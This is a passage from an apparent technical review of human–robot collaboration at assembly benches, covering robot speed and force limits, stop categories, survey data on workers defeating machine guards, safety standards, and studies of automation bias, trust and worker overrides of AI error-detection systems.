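For example, with a hand of 0.6 kg, a robot with 5 kg of moving mass, a stiffness of 75,000 N/m and an allowed force of 280 N, the speed limit is about 1.4 m/s if the hand is free to move away. If the hand is resting against a fixture, it can't give way, so *μ* is the robot's full 5 kg and the speed limit drops to about 0.46 m/s. A squeeze that lasts has a lower force limit.

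The pressure limit is often stricter than the force limit, because a sharp corner concentrates the force on a small area. A cobot that is safe carrying a plastic cover may be unsafe carrying a sheet-metal bracket, so the plant has to assess the part along with the robot.

The two methods can work together. In *Safe physical HRI* (2019), a robot slowed down when a person came within 1.58 m and stopped when their head came within 0.85 m. The software tracked separate points on the body, so a designer can keep the robot further from the head than from the hands.

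### Hand guiding and locked tools

In *hand guiding*, the worker pushes the robot's arm and the robot follows. The robot can hold the weight of a casting while the worker steers it onto the fixture. The arm could also correct the worker by moving freely towards the right hole and resisting movement towards the wrong one. The resistance should be weak enough for the worker to push through, since the system may have identified the wrong hole.

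Locking a tool doesn't move the worker's hand, but a worker whose tool won't start will probably keep squeezing the trigger, so the tool could start unexpectedly when it unlocks. The controller should require the worker to release the trigger and press it again.

A tool lock with the same false alarm rate as the tangram software would block more than one in five correct screws. Locks therefore work best with a simple, reliable signal, such as a count of completed screws. Published trials of tool locks at assembly benches are hard to find.

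### Moving the worker's own muscles

Electrical muscle stimulation makes a muscle contract by sending current through electrodes on the skin. In *Preemptive Action* (Kasahara, Nishida and Lopes, 2019), the muscle contracted less than 0.04 seconds after the command, whereas a person needs at least 0.2 seconds to respond to a cue. In principle, a stimulator could therefore stop a worker's hand when a warning would come too late.

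The drawback is a loss of the *sense of agency*, the feeling of having done something oneself. Kasahara's group asked 12 people to tap a target on a touchscreen as soon as it appeared, while a stimulator moved their ring finger at a random moment. They rated each of 50 taps from 1 ("I did not do it") to 7 ("I did it"). When the stimulator acted as the target appeared, the average rating was 1.25. When it acted about 0.3 seconds later, close to their normal reaction time, the average was 6.81, but they were no faster than usual. The researchers recommend a compromise in which people tap 0.08 seconds sooner than they would unaided and keep about half of their sense of agency.

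Unlike help with a movement the worker already wants to make, a correction opposes what the worker is doing, and people then seem to lose the feeling of control almost completely. In *Whose Touch is This?* (Tajima et al., 2022), 15 people chose between two words under confusing instructions, while a stimulator sometimes pushed their finger towards the wrong answer. If the person and the machine chose the same answer, people felt more responsible for it when it was right. If they chose different answers, the ratings depended on who touched the screen first, and whether the machine was pushing towards the right answer made no significant difference. A worker whom a machine moves to the correct part may therefore still feel that the machine did it.

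In *Myo Action*, Tanaka, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested something close to a false correction. Twelve people had to press a sensor when a green light came on and hold still when a red one did, but a conventional stimulator moved their fingers whichever light came on. They could rarely resist it, so they responded correctly in 50.4% of trials, and they rated their control on the red trials at 1.5 out of 7. Three people lost interest in the task, and one "just stopped paying attention". A factory worker who gave up in the same way would be worse off than one with no assistance.

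The same group built a version that waits for the muscle's own electrical signal and then speeds up the contraction. People were right 89.2% of the time and rated their control on red trials at 6.1. But this device speeds up an action the person has already chosen, so a worker who chose the wrong cover would fit it faster.

Weaker guidance may preserve more of the feeling of control. In an experiment in *Replicating and Applying a Neuro-Cognitive Experimental Technique in HCI Research* (2013), software pulled a mouse pointer towards targets. People kept their sense of agency up to a certain strength of pull and lost some of it beyond that, even though the software had correctly identified what they wanted.

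In all these experiments, people tapped or pointed with empty hands, so none shows that a stimulator can safely stop an arm that is carrying a part. An involuntary jerk could easily make the worker drop it. Tajima and colleagues recommend against moving anyone when the system's confidence is low, but accept the loss of agency when it prevents an accident. The case for using stimulation to stop a worker from using the wrong part at an assembly bench is very weak, because a locked tool or a closed bin can prevent the same mistake without moving the worker's body.

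### What needless stops cost

The separation distance is based on the assumption that anyone in the zone might be walking straight at the robot, but most of the time they are passing by or reaching for something else. The margins cause more unnecessary stops by extending the zone into space where a person is in no danger.

A smaller zone causes fewer stops, but the robot must move more slowly or brake harder. In the earlier example, cutting the distance from 1.3 to 1.0 m would limit the robot to about 0.72 m/s. Suppose a robot moves for 30 minutes of a shift, each stop and restart takes 10 seconds, and people enter the larger zone 120 times and the smaller one 20 times (all invented figures). The larger zone would cause 20 minutes of delay. The smaller one would cause about 15, most of it from slower movement. If people entered each zone half as often, the larger zone would cause less delay,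 10 minutes against about 13.

The right zone size therefore depends on foot traffic, which nobody knows when the cell is new. Bajrami and colleagues used a camera to record where people walked over several shifts. They replayed the recordings against each permitted zone, counted the stops it would have caused and chose the zone with the lowest total loss. In one cell, the distance fell from 1.744 to 1.435 m. Productivity rose by an average of 9% across the two cells. They did not publish the number of stops or a comparison with unchanged cells, so something else may explain part of the gain.

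The recordings help a plant choose between zones that all satisfy the formula. They can't justify a distance shorter than the formula requires, because an accident may still happen where people rarely walk.

### How often people defeat safeguards

Workers can avoid needless stops by disabling the safeguard, for example by taping over a sensor or bridging a switch. *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, from DGUV, the umbrella body for Germany's accident insurers, reports a survey of 839 people between 2020 and 2022, most of them safety professionals. On average, they estimated that safeguards were defeated on 27.2% of machines, temporarily on 17.2% and permanently on 10%. Of those surveyed, 25.7% knew of a resulting accident at a company they worked for or supervised.

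| Safeguard | Respondents who said people defeat it frequently or permanently |
|---|---|
| Movable guards, such as doors with a safety switch | 45.4% |
| Fixed guards, such as fences | 32.1% |
| Protective devices, such as light barriers and two-hand controls | 14.9% |

The survey covers machines of all kinds, not just cobots, and its figures are estimates, not counts. DGUV attributes the low figure in the last row to people finding protective devices less of a hindrance. A laser scanner around a robot belongs in that row, but it would probably lose that advantage if it kept stopping the robot for passers-by.

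Respondents most often said that people defeat safeguards for troubleshooting (63.3%), followed by setting up (52.1%) and repairs (51.1%). This matters for assembly systems because every false lock or stop creates a small fault that somebody has to clear in a hurry. *Machine safety* (2012), from KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety in standards work, attributes much of the defeating to machines that offer no safe way to do such tasks. A cobot cell therefore needs a slow, supervised mode for clearing faults.

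About half the respondents (50.7%) said a superior had known about a defeated safeguard. Where managers tolerated the practice, people defeated safeguards on 33% of machines, compared with 22.9% elsewhere, and 36.8% of respondents reported an accident, compared with 17.9% elsewhere. Tolerance may not fully explain these differences, because small companies tolerate the practice more and may differ in other ways.

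Bypassing doesn't seem to have become much less common in metalworking. Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006) questioned about 1,000 experts and examined about 200 machines for *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*, and their main estimate was 37%. The newer survey's estimate for wood and metal companies was 39.6%, although 57.3% of all respondents thought the practice had declined. The two studies asked somewhat different questions, so the comparison is rough.

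### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping a robot removes the danger of being hit, but it can leave someone trapped. If the arm has pressed a finger against a fixture, stopping it keeps the pressure on. The arm may need to back off a few millimetres, or the worker may need to be able to push it away while its power is off. Backing off can tighten the trap if the hand is caught between two sections of the arm that close as it retreats. The designer has to work out how to free the worker from each position in which the robot could trap someone.

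IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop.

| Category | What happens | Weakness at an assembly bench |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off at once and the brakes grip | The arm may leave its path, and it can't back off a trapped hand |
| 1 | The motors bring the arm to rest, then power goes off | The arm can't back off after the stop |
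| 2 | The motors bring the arm to rest and hold it there with power on | A control fault could move the arm, so a safety function has to monitor that it stays still |

A Category 2 stop suits a robot that often stops as people come and go, because the robot can resume quickly. The gripper should keep holding the part in every kind of stop, because a vacuum gripper that loses its air supply along with the arm's power may drop a casting on the person the stop was meant to protect.

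When a robot is pressing in a part, an ordinary stop can leave the part crooked and under tension, and the worker may then try to pull it free by hand. If the only risk is to the part's quality, the robot should finish the stroke or withdraw before it stops. If a hand is in the way, the robot has to stop immediately, even though this may ruin the part.

Restarting adds its own hazard. While the robot is still, the worker may lean in to straighten a part or rest a hand on the arm. A robot that resumes as soon as its sensor shows an empty zone could hit someone the sensor can't see, perhaps behind a fixture. If a person can stand out of the sensor's view, the robot should restart only after someone presses a reset button outside the zone, from a place where they can see all of it. The robot should then start slowly. A larger zone can cause more needless stops, and the restarts that follow can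 offset some of the safety it adds.

### The Turin prototype

At Simeone and colleagues' pump-assembly bench in Turin, the robot intervened only as a last resort, after a warning and a corrective instruction. The warnings came before four of the 14 assembly steps, where errors were frequent and costly, and the software chose speech or pictures based on the worker's profile.

The laboratory trial used seven visual and five spoken warnings, and the robot had to help after one of the visual warnings. This single case shows that the sequence can run from start to finish, but it provides almost no evidence of how often a robot would help or get in the way.

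The full sequence takes 42 to 49 seconds according to the published times, not counting the worker's own attempt at a correction. Detecting the error took 5.9 seconds on average, choosing and drawing a corrective picture 5.0, checking again 4.6 and preparing the robot's instructions 1.6. The robot's help then took 25 to 32 seconds, less for fetching a part than for carrying out a task. The delay is small for a pump that takes about 25 minutes to build, but it would use up most of a one-minute cycle.

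The design sensibly limits the AI model to starting movements that engineers have programmed in advance, so the model can trigger the wrong movement but can't produce an untested one. But a robot acting on a false alarm from the model could pull out a correct part. When workers told the model that it was wrong, it corrected every case on the second attempt. Workers should therefore get the chance to object before the arm moves.

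### ISO 10218 and the EU Machinery Regulation

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. According to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit*, Part 1 is for robot manufacturers and Part 2 is for the integrators who build the complete cell. A plant that builds its own cell takes on the integrator's job. ISO (2025) published the current edition of Part 2 on 5 February 2025.

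Automation World's *A3 Updates Industrial Robot Safety Standards* reports that the new edition of the industrial robot safety standard absorbs ISO/TS 15066, so the rules on distance and contact are now part of the main standard. ANSI, the American standards institute, also lists among the changes clearer requirements for safety functions, two classes of robots, a maximum-force test for Class I robots and cybersecurity requirements. The safety-equipment maker IDEC notes that the edition drops the term "collaborative robot" and refers instead to collaborative applications. A harmless arm can become dangerous with a knife in its gripper, so it makes sense to assess the whole application.

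Unlike a standard, which buyers often write into contracts, the EU's Machinery Regulation is a law. It replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. DGUV's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* explains that manufacturers have no transition period in which they can choose between the two. The Directive applies to machines placed on the market up to 19 January 2027.

The European Parliament's summary lists six categories of machinery that need an assessment by an independent body. Two involve machine learning: safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that ensure safety functions, and machinery with such systems built in. A camera system that uses machine learning to decide when the robot must stop to protect a worker's hand may well fall into these categories, but a camera that only lights a lamp when the worker picks the wrong cover probably doesn't.

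Software that a supplier trains once and never updates may not be "self-evolving" in the ordinary sense, but the Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated* interprets the category as covering safety systems based on AI. The supplier should settle whether the category applies before selling the system. The article also says manufacturers must now design in "protection against corruption", which matters if a camera on the factory network can start or stop a robot.

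The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) adds that people who modify machinery will have to assess the risk. A plant that connects a mistake detector to an existing cobot should therefore check whether this counts as modifying the machine.

### Why a learned mistake detector can't be the only safeguard

A detector trained to spot wrong covers can't be expected to react when a robot is about to hit a worker holding the right cover.

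It would also miss too much, as the tangram software's 77% recall suggests. ISO 13849, the standard for the reliability of safety controls, grades them by performance level. At level d, which is common for robot cells, the control system must average less than one dangerous failure per million hours, or about 500 years of full-time work. This limit covers equipment failures, not misjudgements, so it isn't directly comparable with recall, but the gap is very large. To show by testing alone that a detector is that reliable, a plant would need to run it for about three million hours without a dangerous failure.

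A safety-rated scanner also monitors itself and stops the robot if the scanner's window is dirty or its electronics fail. A learned detector may report nothing when a hand or a shadow hides the scene, which looks the same as a safe situation.

Slow detection makes the protective distance impractically long. If the robot in the earlier example had to wait 5.9 seconds for the Turin software, that distance would be about 16 m.

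The best argument for learned cameras is that they could prevent many needless stops by telling people from machines and measuring how people move. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* takes this approach. In the DGUV survey, 72.4% of respondents chose intelligent safeguards, including cameras of this kind, as a way to discourage people from bypassing safeguards. But to prevent a stop, the camera must be able to override the cautious response, so a mistake could injure someone.

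A plant can avoid this by letting the learned system slow or stop the robot earlier than the certified safety function would, but never later. This still needs testing, because an unexpected stop can trap a hand or leave someone holding a load. Bajrami and colleagues gave their camera less control. It only proposed a new zone, which a safety engineer then reviewed, so its errors could waste time but could make the cell less safe only if the review missed them. Without this arrangement, the companies would not have allowed the camera into their working cells.

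## How people respond to being corrected

A correction can fail even when the software is right and the cue is well chosen, because the worker still has to respond to it. Suppose a light and the words "wrong part" warn the worker assembling the pneumatic cylinder that they are holding the rear cover. They have to notice the cue, believe it, stop their hand, reconsider which cover they have and act on the answer. The table gives a likely failure at each stage. Its last column covers the case where the worker had the right cover and the software misread it.

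| Stage | The correction is right | The correction is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Misses the cue and fits the wrong cover | Misses the cue, which does no harm |
| Believing | Takes it for another false alarm | Assumes the camera has seen something they missed |
| Stopping | Stops after the cover has landed | Breaks off a correct movement and loses their place |
| Reconsidering | Checks the seal, which is fine, and overlooks the cover | Looks at the right cover and begins to doubt it |
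| Acting | Swaps the cover but forgets to move the seal across | Puts the right cover back and fits the wrong one |

A missed or disbelieved alarm wastes a warning. The bottom right-hand case is worse, because the system itself causes a mistake.

### When a worker who was right obeys

Obeying a wrong correction is understandable. Practised workers rarely suspect their own slips, so a worker who hears "wrong part" can't judge the correction by how sure they felt. They have to check the part, and the right and wrong covers look much the same.

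*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence that contradicts it. It leads to omission errors, in which people overlook a problem because the system did not flag it, and commission errors, in which they follow a wrong output.

Experts make commission errors too. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts, more than half of them with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI system's estimate beside each image. The AI was very accurate on about half the images and often far off on the rest. An answer counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that one DNA sequencing method requires.

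In 67 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, the expert switched to the AI's side of the 25% line. The switch corrected a wrong answer 29 times and spoiled a right one 38 times. Yet when the experts had no time limit, the advice reduced their average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points, so a plant that looks only at average quality could miss this kind of damage.

Experts gave up a right answer after wrong advice in 38 of the 560 estimates, or about 7%, in line with the 6% to 11% that Rosbach and colleagues cite from earlier medical studies. The 560 include images on which the advice was right, so experts who were right and received wrong advice switched to a wrong answer more than 7% of the time. But nobody repeated the task without the AI, and some experts might have changed their minds after two weeks anyway.

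A ten-second countdown did not make these reversals more frequent (19 out of 280 both with and without it), but it did make them worse. The spoiled estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it.

Assembly workers can often see the answer in their hand, so they may give way less often than the pathologists did. But when most alarms are false, a small share is enough to do net harm. Suppose workers act on a share *h* of the correct alarms, and swap a right part for a wrong one after a share *o* of the false ones. The system causes as many mistakes as it prevents when

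*o* = *h* × precision / (1 − precision)

The table uses an *h* of 0.9, an invented figure.

| Precision | False alarms per correct alarm | Share of false alarms obeyed at which harm equals benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 1.2 | 74% |
| 10% | 9 | 10% |
| 3.4% | 29 | 3% |

The last row shows the tangram software used by a worker who misplaces one part in a hundred. If that worker gave in to one in every 32 false alarms, the system would cause as many mistakes as it prevented, before counting lost time.

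A mistake caused by a false correction is hardest to catch if the same software then inspects the result. If the software mistook a front cover for a rear one and told the worker to swap it, it may well mistake the rear cover for a front one and show a green light. The plant then records a prevented error, although the worker has the wrong cover. A step that is expensive to undo should therefore have a check that doesn't depend on the same camera, such as a pin in the fixture that only the front cover fits over.

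### Making the correction easy to check

People don't always check a machine's advice, even when they easily could. Rejc (2026), in *Investigating Trust in AI and Overreliance on AI-Generated Guidance*, gave 18 people an augmented-reality headset with an AI assistant that guided them through mixing coloured water in a small pumping rig. In the first of three tasks, the assistant gave wrong instructions for three of the 16 steps. The errors were plausible, but a correct manual was open at the relevant page beside the assistant's window. Some people followed the wrong instructions anyway. Those who trusted the AI more followed more of them and did worse on the task. Eye tracking showed that they also checked less.

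Rejc found that errors and trust went together, but the study doesn't show whether trust made people careless. Rejc measured trust after the task, and people who hadn't spotted the errors had no reason to trust the assistant less.

Effort also affects how people respond to a correction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. An assembly worker can swap a cover in about a second, so obeying a correction is quicker than rejecting it if rejecting it means finding a button, waiting for the screen and explaining the decision.

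The message can also make checking easier. The wording "check the cover" prompts the worker to look at the part rather than just obey, as they might if told "take the other cover". A picture can then show what to look for. Only the front cover has a hole for the piston rod, so a picture of that hole would let the worker tell at a glance whether they have the right cover.

A little evidence supports showing workers the reasons for a correction. *RegulAR* (2026) presents an assistant for augmented-reality glasses that stores which steps depend on which others. When something goes wrong, it shows the type of error, how it affects later steps and how to recover. Twelve people rated it better for understanding the task and recovering from mistakes than a version that used the AI model alone. These ratings don't show whether people rejected more wrong corrections.

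### Who gets the credit for a right correction

In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) used an office task to test whether people trust a system more each time it catches a mistake. Each of 157 people played a student planning a semester with an adviser. In about half the sessions, the student picked a course that broke the rules and the adviser overlooked it. Then either the adviser found the problem in a rule book, the adviser called up an AI assistant that found it, or an AI monitoring the session flagged it. Every student ended up with a valid schedule.

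The paper describes the AI that the adviser calls up as "proactive" and the one that monitors by itself as "reactive". In assembly work, most people would use those words the other way round. Afterwards, the students rated how likely they were to use the adviser again, from 1 to 7.

| Who caught the mistake | Sessions without a mistake | Sessions with a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser, from the rule book | 6.36 | 4.39 |
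| An AI that the adviser called up | 6.10 | 4.89 |
| An AI that monitored by itself | 5.93 | 5.32 |

The mistake clearly lowered people's trust in the adviser and their willingness to return. The AI that caught it gained no trust in either arrangement. The adviser seems to have lost the least trust when the AI monitored by itself, but the differences between the three arrangements were not significant.

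The students watched somebody else being corrected, so they correspond to a supervisor or a colleague at the next bench, not to the worker. A visible correction probably counts against a worker too, even when the product turns out fine, which is a reason to show corrections about quality only to the worker. The result for the AI applies less well to assembly work, because the AI was always right and the students had no way to check it, whereas a worker at a bench sees the system's mistakes as well as its successes.

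### Trust after a wrong correction

Trust in a robot can fall faster than it rises. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), 30 people worked with a robot on two construction tasks and rated their trust in it from 0 to 100. The average was 65.3 before they worked with it and 76.5 after it delivered materials successfully. After a failure, the robot apologised and showed a sad face, which brought trust back to 65.6. The paper reports that this repaired 44% of the loss, which implies that trust had dropped to about 57. One success had therefore raised trust by 11 points, and one failure had lowered it by nearly 20. After a second failure, in the other task, an apology repaired 38% of the loss and trust settled at 61.0.

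An early mistake can have a lasting effect on trust. In Rejc's experiment, trust fell after the first task and then levelled off, although the assistant made no mistakes in the next two tasks.

A machine's behaviour after its own mistake also matters. In Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, 54 people each solved six tangram puzzles with a robot that placed four of the seven pieces. The robot failed in every second puzzle. It froze for 15 seconds, put a triangle where the parallelogram belonged, or failed to grip a piece and carried on as if holding it. Some people saw the same failure three times, and others saw three different ones.

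People's trust in the robot and their view of its intelligence fell less when it always failed in the same way. They also rated the robot higher when it acknowledged a failure, even vaguely, than when it did not, especially if it had misplaced a piece or failed to grip one.

The robot was failing at its own work, not wrongly correcting a person, but assembly software can recover from a wrong correction in a similar way. When it detects that the cover was right, it can show "cover is right" as well as turning off the red light. A user of *Pro²Assist*, the assistant on augmented-reality glasses, described a similar recovery. When the user reached for cinnamon, the glasses identified the target as banana slices, then corrected the error once the user had picked up the cinnamon. The developers concluded that people accept brief errors if the system recovers quickly.

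After a failure, the system shouldn't promise to do better. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot that made such a promise and failed again lost more trust than one that hadn't responded to its failure.

It would be more useful for a plant to tell workers which mistakes the system recognises well and which parts it tends to confuse than simply to try to raise their trust. If workers know that a camera often misreads the black cover under the evening lights, they can discount that alarm and still heed the rest. The apology in the construction experiment restored trust without making the robot any more reliable, and at an assembly bench that could lead workers to obey more wrong corrections.

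### Late corrections and unwelcome questions

An accurate correction may still be useless if it comes after the worker has acted. There is little evidence on how people react to poor timing. In the *Pro²Assist* trial, 20 users did kitchen tasks such as making tea. Eight rated the timing as excellent and 11 as acceptable. Three noticed messages that came too early, in the middle of a step, but didn't mind them much. One of them was still scooping peanut butter when the glasses reported that the step was finished.

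Late advice bothered one user who had done the task before and didn't want to wait for an instruction on a short, simple step. The developers suggest that experienced people tolerate late advice less because they are ready to act sooner. This is plausible, but it rests largely on one person's comment, which was about instructions rather than alarms. A practised worker might well accept a late alarm about a real mistake, because the alternative is to find out at final inspection.

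Interruptions can also annoy people without making them work worse. In *Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming* (Mannem, Macke and colleagues, 2023), 30 students each walked to one of four stations while remembering ten words. A robot had to bring the right pen to the station, and on the way it asked where the student was going. A researcher secretly controlled the robot so that it always brought the right one.

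Students recalled about 7.5 of the ten words whether or not the robot asked them questions. But they rated the robot as less helpful when it asked, whatever the question, its timing or the robot's distance. They found it significantly more distracting only when it asked from five metres away or asked the open question "What station are you going to?" instead of a yes-or-no question.

The round without questions always came first, so the students may have been fresher or more tolerant then. The differences in ratings were often less than one point out of five, and the students' hands were free. Even so, the experiment suggests that an unsure system can avoid a wrong correction by asking a short question from close by. "Front cover?" on the bench beside the part is probably better than "Which step are you on?" from a loudspeaker. A worker with the right cover can ignore the question or nod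 and carry on.

Tanjim, St. George and colleagues (2025), in *Help or Hindrance*, found that people responded more warmly to a robot that gave information instead of asking for it. They had 84 people practise resuscitation on a manikin in teams of three or four, using a robotic supply cart that a researcher controlled. People rated the cart more useful when it gave cues than when it didn't. It did best when it spoke the drawer number and used lights for reminders, a combination that also reduced the teams' workload.

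In the pilot, people started searching the drawers before the instruction "Kindly open drawer 1" had ended, so the researchers shortened it to "Drawer 1". The results are ratings, which don't show whether the teams worked faster or made fewer errors. Still, people seem more willing to forgive an interruption when it saves them trouble.

### Learning from help and depending on it

Frequent feedback improves performance during practice, but it can harm later unaided work because learners no longer have to process the information in the task itself. Psychologists Alan Salmoni, Richard Schmidt and Charles Walter proposed this *guidance hypothesis* in 1984. For example, a worker who gets a green light after every snap fit may never learn to recognise the click.

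If this applies to assembly work, a trial in which the system is always on could show steady improvement while workers become less able to manage without it. Only a later test with the system switched off would reveal this.

Delphin and colleagues had the hypothesis in mind in their piston trial but didn't include such a test. Eight employees of the institute, none with assembly experience, put together and took apart the pneumatic cylinder 6 to 12 times each, 70 times in total. Full guidance showed the next bin, the part's position, written instructions and a looping video of an expert. A middle version showed a table of steps and results. The version called "no guidance" showed only the step's name and status.

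People moved more smoothly with full guidance, with fewer jerks and brief stops. Compared with full guidance, the combined score for movement quality was 0.27 points lower with the middle version and 0.42 points lower with no guidance, both significant differences. Completion time and the number of failed steps (11 with full guidance and nine with each of the others) did not differ detectably, but with so few people, a difference in time of about 10% either way could have gone unnoticed. People improved at similar rates in all three versions, as far as the data show.

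The trial compared amounts of instruction and doesn't show what happens without any correction, because even the version without guidance turned red when a step failed. Participants also alternated between versions, so skills learned with one carried over to the others. The finding that people moved better but worked no faster is therefore weak evidence for either side of the argument about dependence.

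*Practice With Less AI Makes Perfect* gives more direct support. In this experiment, 102 people learned a quality-control task with an AI system that made the decisions for some and only helped others decide. People whose AI made every decision felt less autonomous, were less motivated and engaged, and acquired less skill. Those with partial help coped better when the AI failed. Quality control involves judging parts more than handling them, but a worker deciding which cover to pick up is also making a judgement.

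Similar concerns apply to headsets that show every step. *From Following to Understanding* (2025) cites earlier work suggesting that people who follow such instructions may be worse at noticing earlier mistakes and remember less of the task. The study added prompts meant to make people think about what they are doing. However, in some trials of headset instructions, people made fewer errors even after the headset came off, so dependence isn't inevitable.

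A bench can give partial help by letting a learner look for the mistake first. If the cover is loose on the tube, the system could show "check the last step", and name the cover only if the worker hasn't found the problem after, say, ten seconds. This would be a bad idea for glue, because the worker has no time to think.

### Novices, experts and workers with cognitive impairments

Novices make more mistakes than experienced workers, so they have more to gain from corrections and a larger share of their alarms will be correct. This gives them more reason to obey the system, but they are also less able to tell when it is wrong. Rosbach and colleagues cite a study in which less experienced doctors were more likely to change a diagnosis when a computer disagreed.

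In one study of pathologists, experience reduced reliance on the AI only modestly. Reliance averaged 0.51 on a scale from 0, for ignoring the AI's estimate, to 1, for adopting it completely. The study grouped the pathologists into four bands, from under five years' experience to over 15, and reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up. The most experienced would therefore be about 0.18 below the least experienced, other things being equal. Experience offers some protection against the system's mistakes, but a plant can't rely on it to catch them.

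Because experts are usually right, most of the alarms they receive are false, and each false alarm interrupts good work. The same software at the same threshold can therefore help a trainee but hinder an expert. Experts can also manage with shorter messages than novices, because they usually know which part they meant to use.

For workers with cognitive impairments, the best evidence on assembly is about how help is presented. In Funk's experiment, a simple projected outline made the task less demanding, and in the sheltered-workshop trial by Kosch and colleagues, the tone frightened three of 12 people. None of the experiments described above on obeying wrong advice or depending on help looked at this group. Some of these workers may be used to supervisors correcting them and so be quick to obey a machine. This is a guess, but a supervisor can easily test it by watching what they do when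 the system makes a mistake.

Dependence also means something different here. If someone can do a job only with the help of a projected outline, removing it to build their independence may take away the job. Permanent help is a reasonable choice in that case, provided that the plant has a plan for when the projector fails. People in this group also vary widely, so a supervisor who knows the person is a better guide to the right level of help than a general category.

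### Reducing help as skill grows

The guidance hypothesis and the training experiment are the main arguments for *fading*, which means reducing help as a worker becomes able to do without it. The preferences of the eight people in the piston trial also fit. Five of them chose the middle version as best for learning, and five chose full guidance for relearning the job from scratch. For daily use, four wanted no guidance, three wanted the middle version and one wanted full guidance. But no experiment described here has compared fading with constant help at an assembly bench.

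Instructions can disappear completely once workers have the skill to know which cover comes next. Even experts slip, though, so an alarm should stay wherever a slip would be expensive or go unnoticed. The table gives an example for an imagined bench.

| Worker's record on the step | Instructions | Corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Still learning the step | Next part and its place | Early for costly mistakes, otherwise afterwards and with the reason |
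| Usually right without help | On request | Short, with time to find the mistake first |
| Reliably right without help | None | Only for mistakes that are costly or hard to see |
| Back after a long break, or a new product variant | On request at first, full if mistakes return | As for a worker who is usually right |

The system should judge a worker's skill on each step separately, since a worker may be expert at the tie rods and new to a seal. It also has to judge unaided work, because a good record with the help switched on is weak evidence of how the worker would do without it. On steps that are easy to undo, it can stay silent for a while and leave any mistakes to a later check.

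More silent trials are needed than it may seem. A worker with a true error rate of 1% would have about a 5% chance of completing 300 units without a mistake (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05) and about a 74% chance of completing 30, so 30 perfect units are weak evidence of a lower error rate. At 60 units a shift, 300 units take a full week.

A worker should be able to turn the help back on at any time without having to make a mistake first. Somebody who has slept badly or is returning from sick leave often knows that they need more help that day before the camera can detect it.

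## The worker's power to refuse, and what the system records

Letting workers turn the help back on is an easy decision, because it does no harm if they didn't need it. Letting them override a correction is harder, because they may be wrong.

Suppose the camera misreads the front cover of the cylinder as a rear one, and the screwdriver won't start. The worker can see the hole for the piston rod and knows that the cover is right. With an override button, they can carry on. Otherwise, they have to fetch somebody or fit the wrong cover to get the tool running. But if the camera is right and the worker, late in a shift, mistakes a rear cover for the front one they expect, pressing the button produces a faulty cylinder.

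### The case for limiting overrides

Practised workers rarely suspect they have made a mistake, so they will press the button to refuse a correction almost as readily when they are wrong as when they are right. After enough false alarms, they may press it without looking, just as some students in experiments by Manzey's group ignored nearly every alarm when they had no way to check whether it was real.

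Trained people also overrule correct machines when they have time to think. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, pumps started automatically to cool the reactor. The operators, misled by an instrument, thought there was too much water and cut the flow, and part of the core melted.

The system may also weaken the worker's judgment. Billing and colleagues summarise a study in which people searched for defects alone or with a robot partner. Those working alone found more defects on average, perhaps because the others relied on the robot and paid less attention. If assembly workers do the same, a plant can't assume that a worker who overrides an alarm has looked as carefully as they would have without the system.

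### The case for giving workers the last word

A worker often has information the camera lacks. They can feel that a part has seated, and they may know that an engineer approved a different washer that morning. When mistakes are rare, most of a detector's alarms are false, so a worker who disagrees with an alarm is usually right.

A machine that repeats an action after people have corrected it can be deadly. On the Boeing 737 MAX, flight software that relied on a single sensor pushed the nose down when the sensor failed, and did so again after the pilots corrected it. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Pilots could switch off the motor that the software controlled, but the crew of the first plane didn't know the software existed. An override is of little use unless people know about it and can reach it in time.

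The other argument is that a worker who can't refuse a correction but still signs for the finished unit is responsible for something they don't control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash, because the person absorbs the blame and so protects the technology.

### How often a refusal would be wrong

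The two sides disagree partly because they have different detectors in mind. Suppose workers dismiss 10% of correct alarms and 95% of false ones (invented figures). The table shows what would happen to 100 alarms at different levels of precision.

| Precision | Alarms dismissed | Correct alarms among them | Share of dismissals that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4% | 92 | 0.3 | 0.4% |
| 45% | 57 | 4.5 | 8% |
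| 90% | 19 | 9 | 49% |
| 99% | 11 | 9.9 | 91% |

The first row shows the tangram software from Mokhtar's group, used by a worker who misplaces one part in a hundred. About 97 in 100 alarms would be false, so a worker who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right about 97% of the time. A lock without an override would block about 97 correct actions for every three mistakes it prevented. In the last row, which might describe a sensor that counts finished screws, a worker who overrides the alarm is nearly always wrong.

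The case for giving workers the last word on quality is therefore much stronger for the camera systems available in 2026. Limiting overrides is most justified where a simple, reliable sensor checks something the worker can't see, such as torque or a hidden seal.

### Five designs for an override

Published comparisons of override designs at assembly benches are hard to find, so the table rests on reasoning about the errors and their costs.

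| Design | Quality error | Danger to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Dismiss once | Best for most errors the worker can see | Only for an advance warning, never for the stop itself |
| Silence for a time | For a message that has become a nuisance | Not suitable |
| Continue with a reason | For steps that are costly to undo | Not suitable |
| Ask a supervisor | For rare errors that nobody can undo or see | For restarting after a fault, with a safety check |
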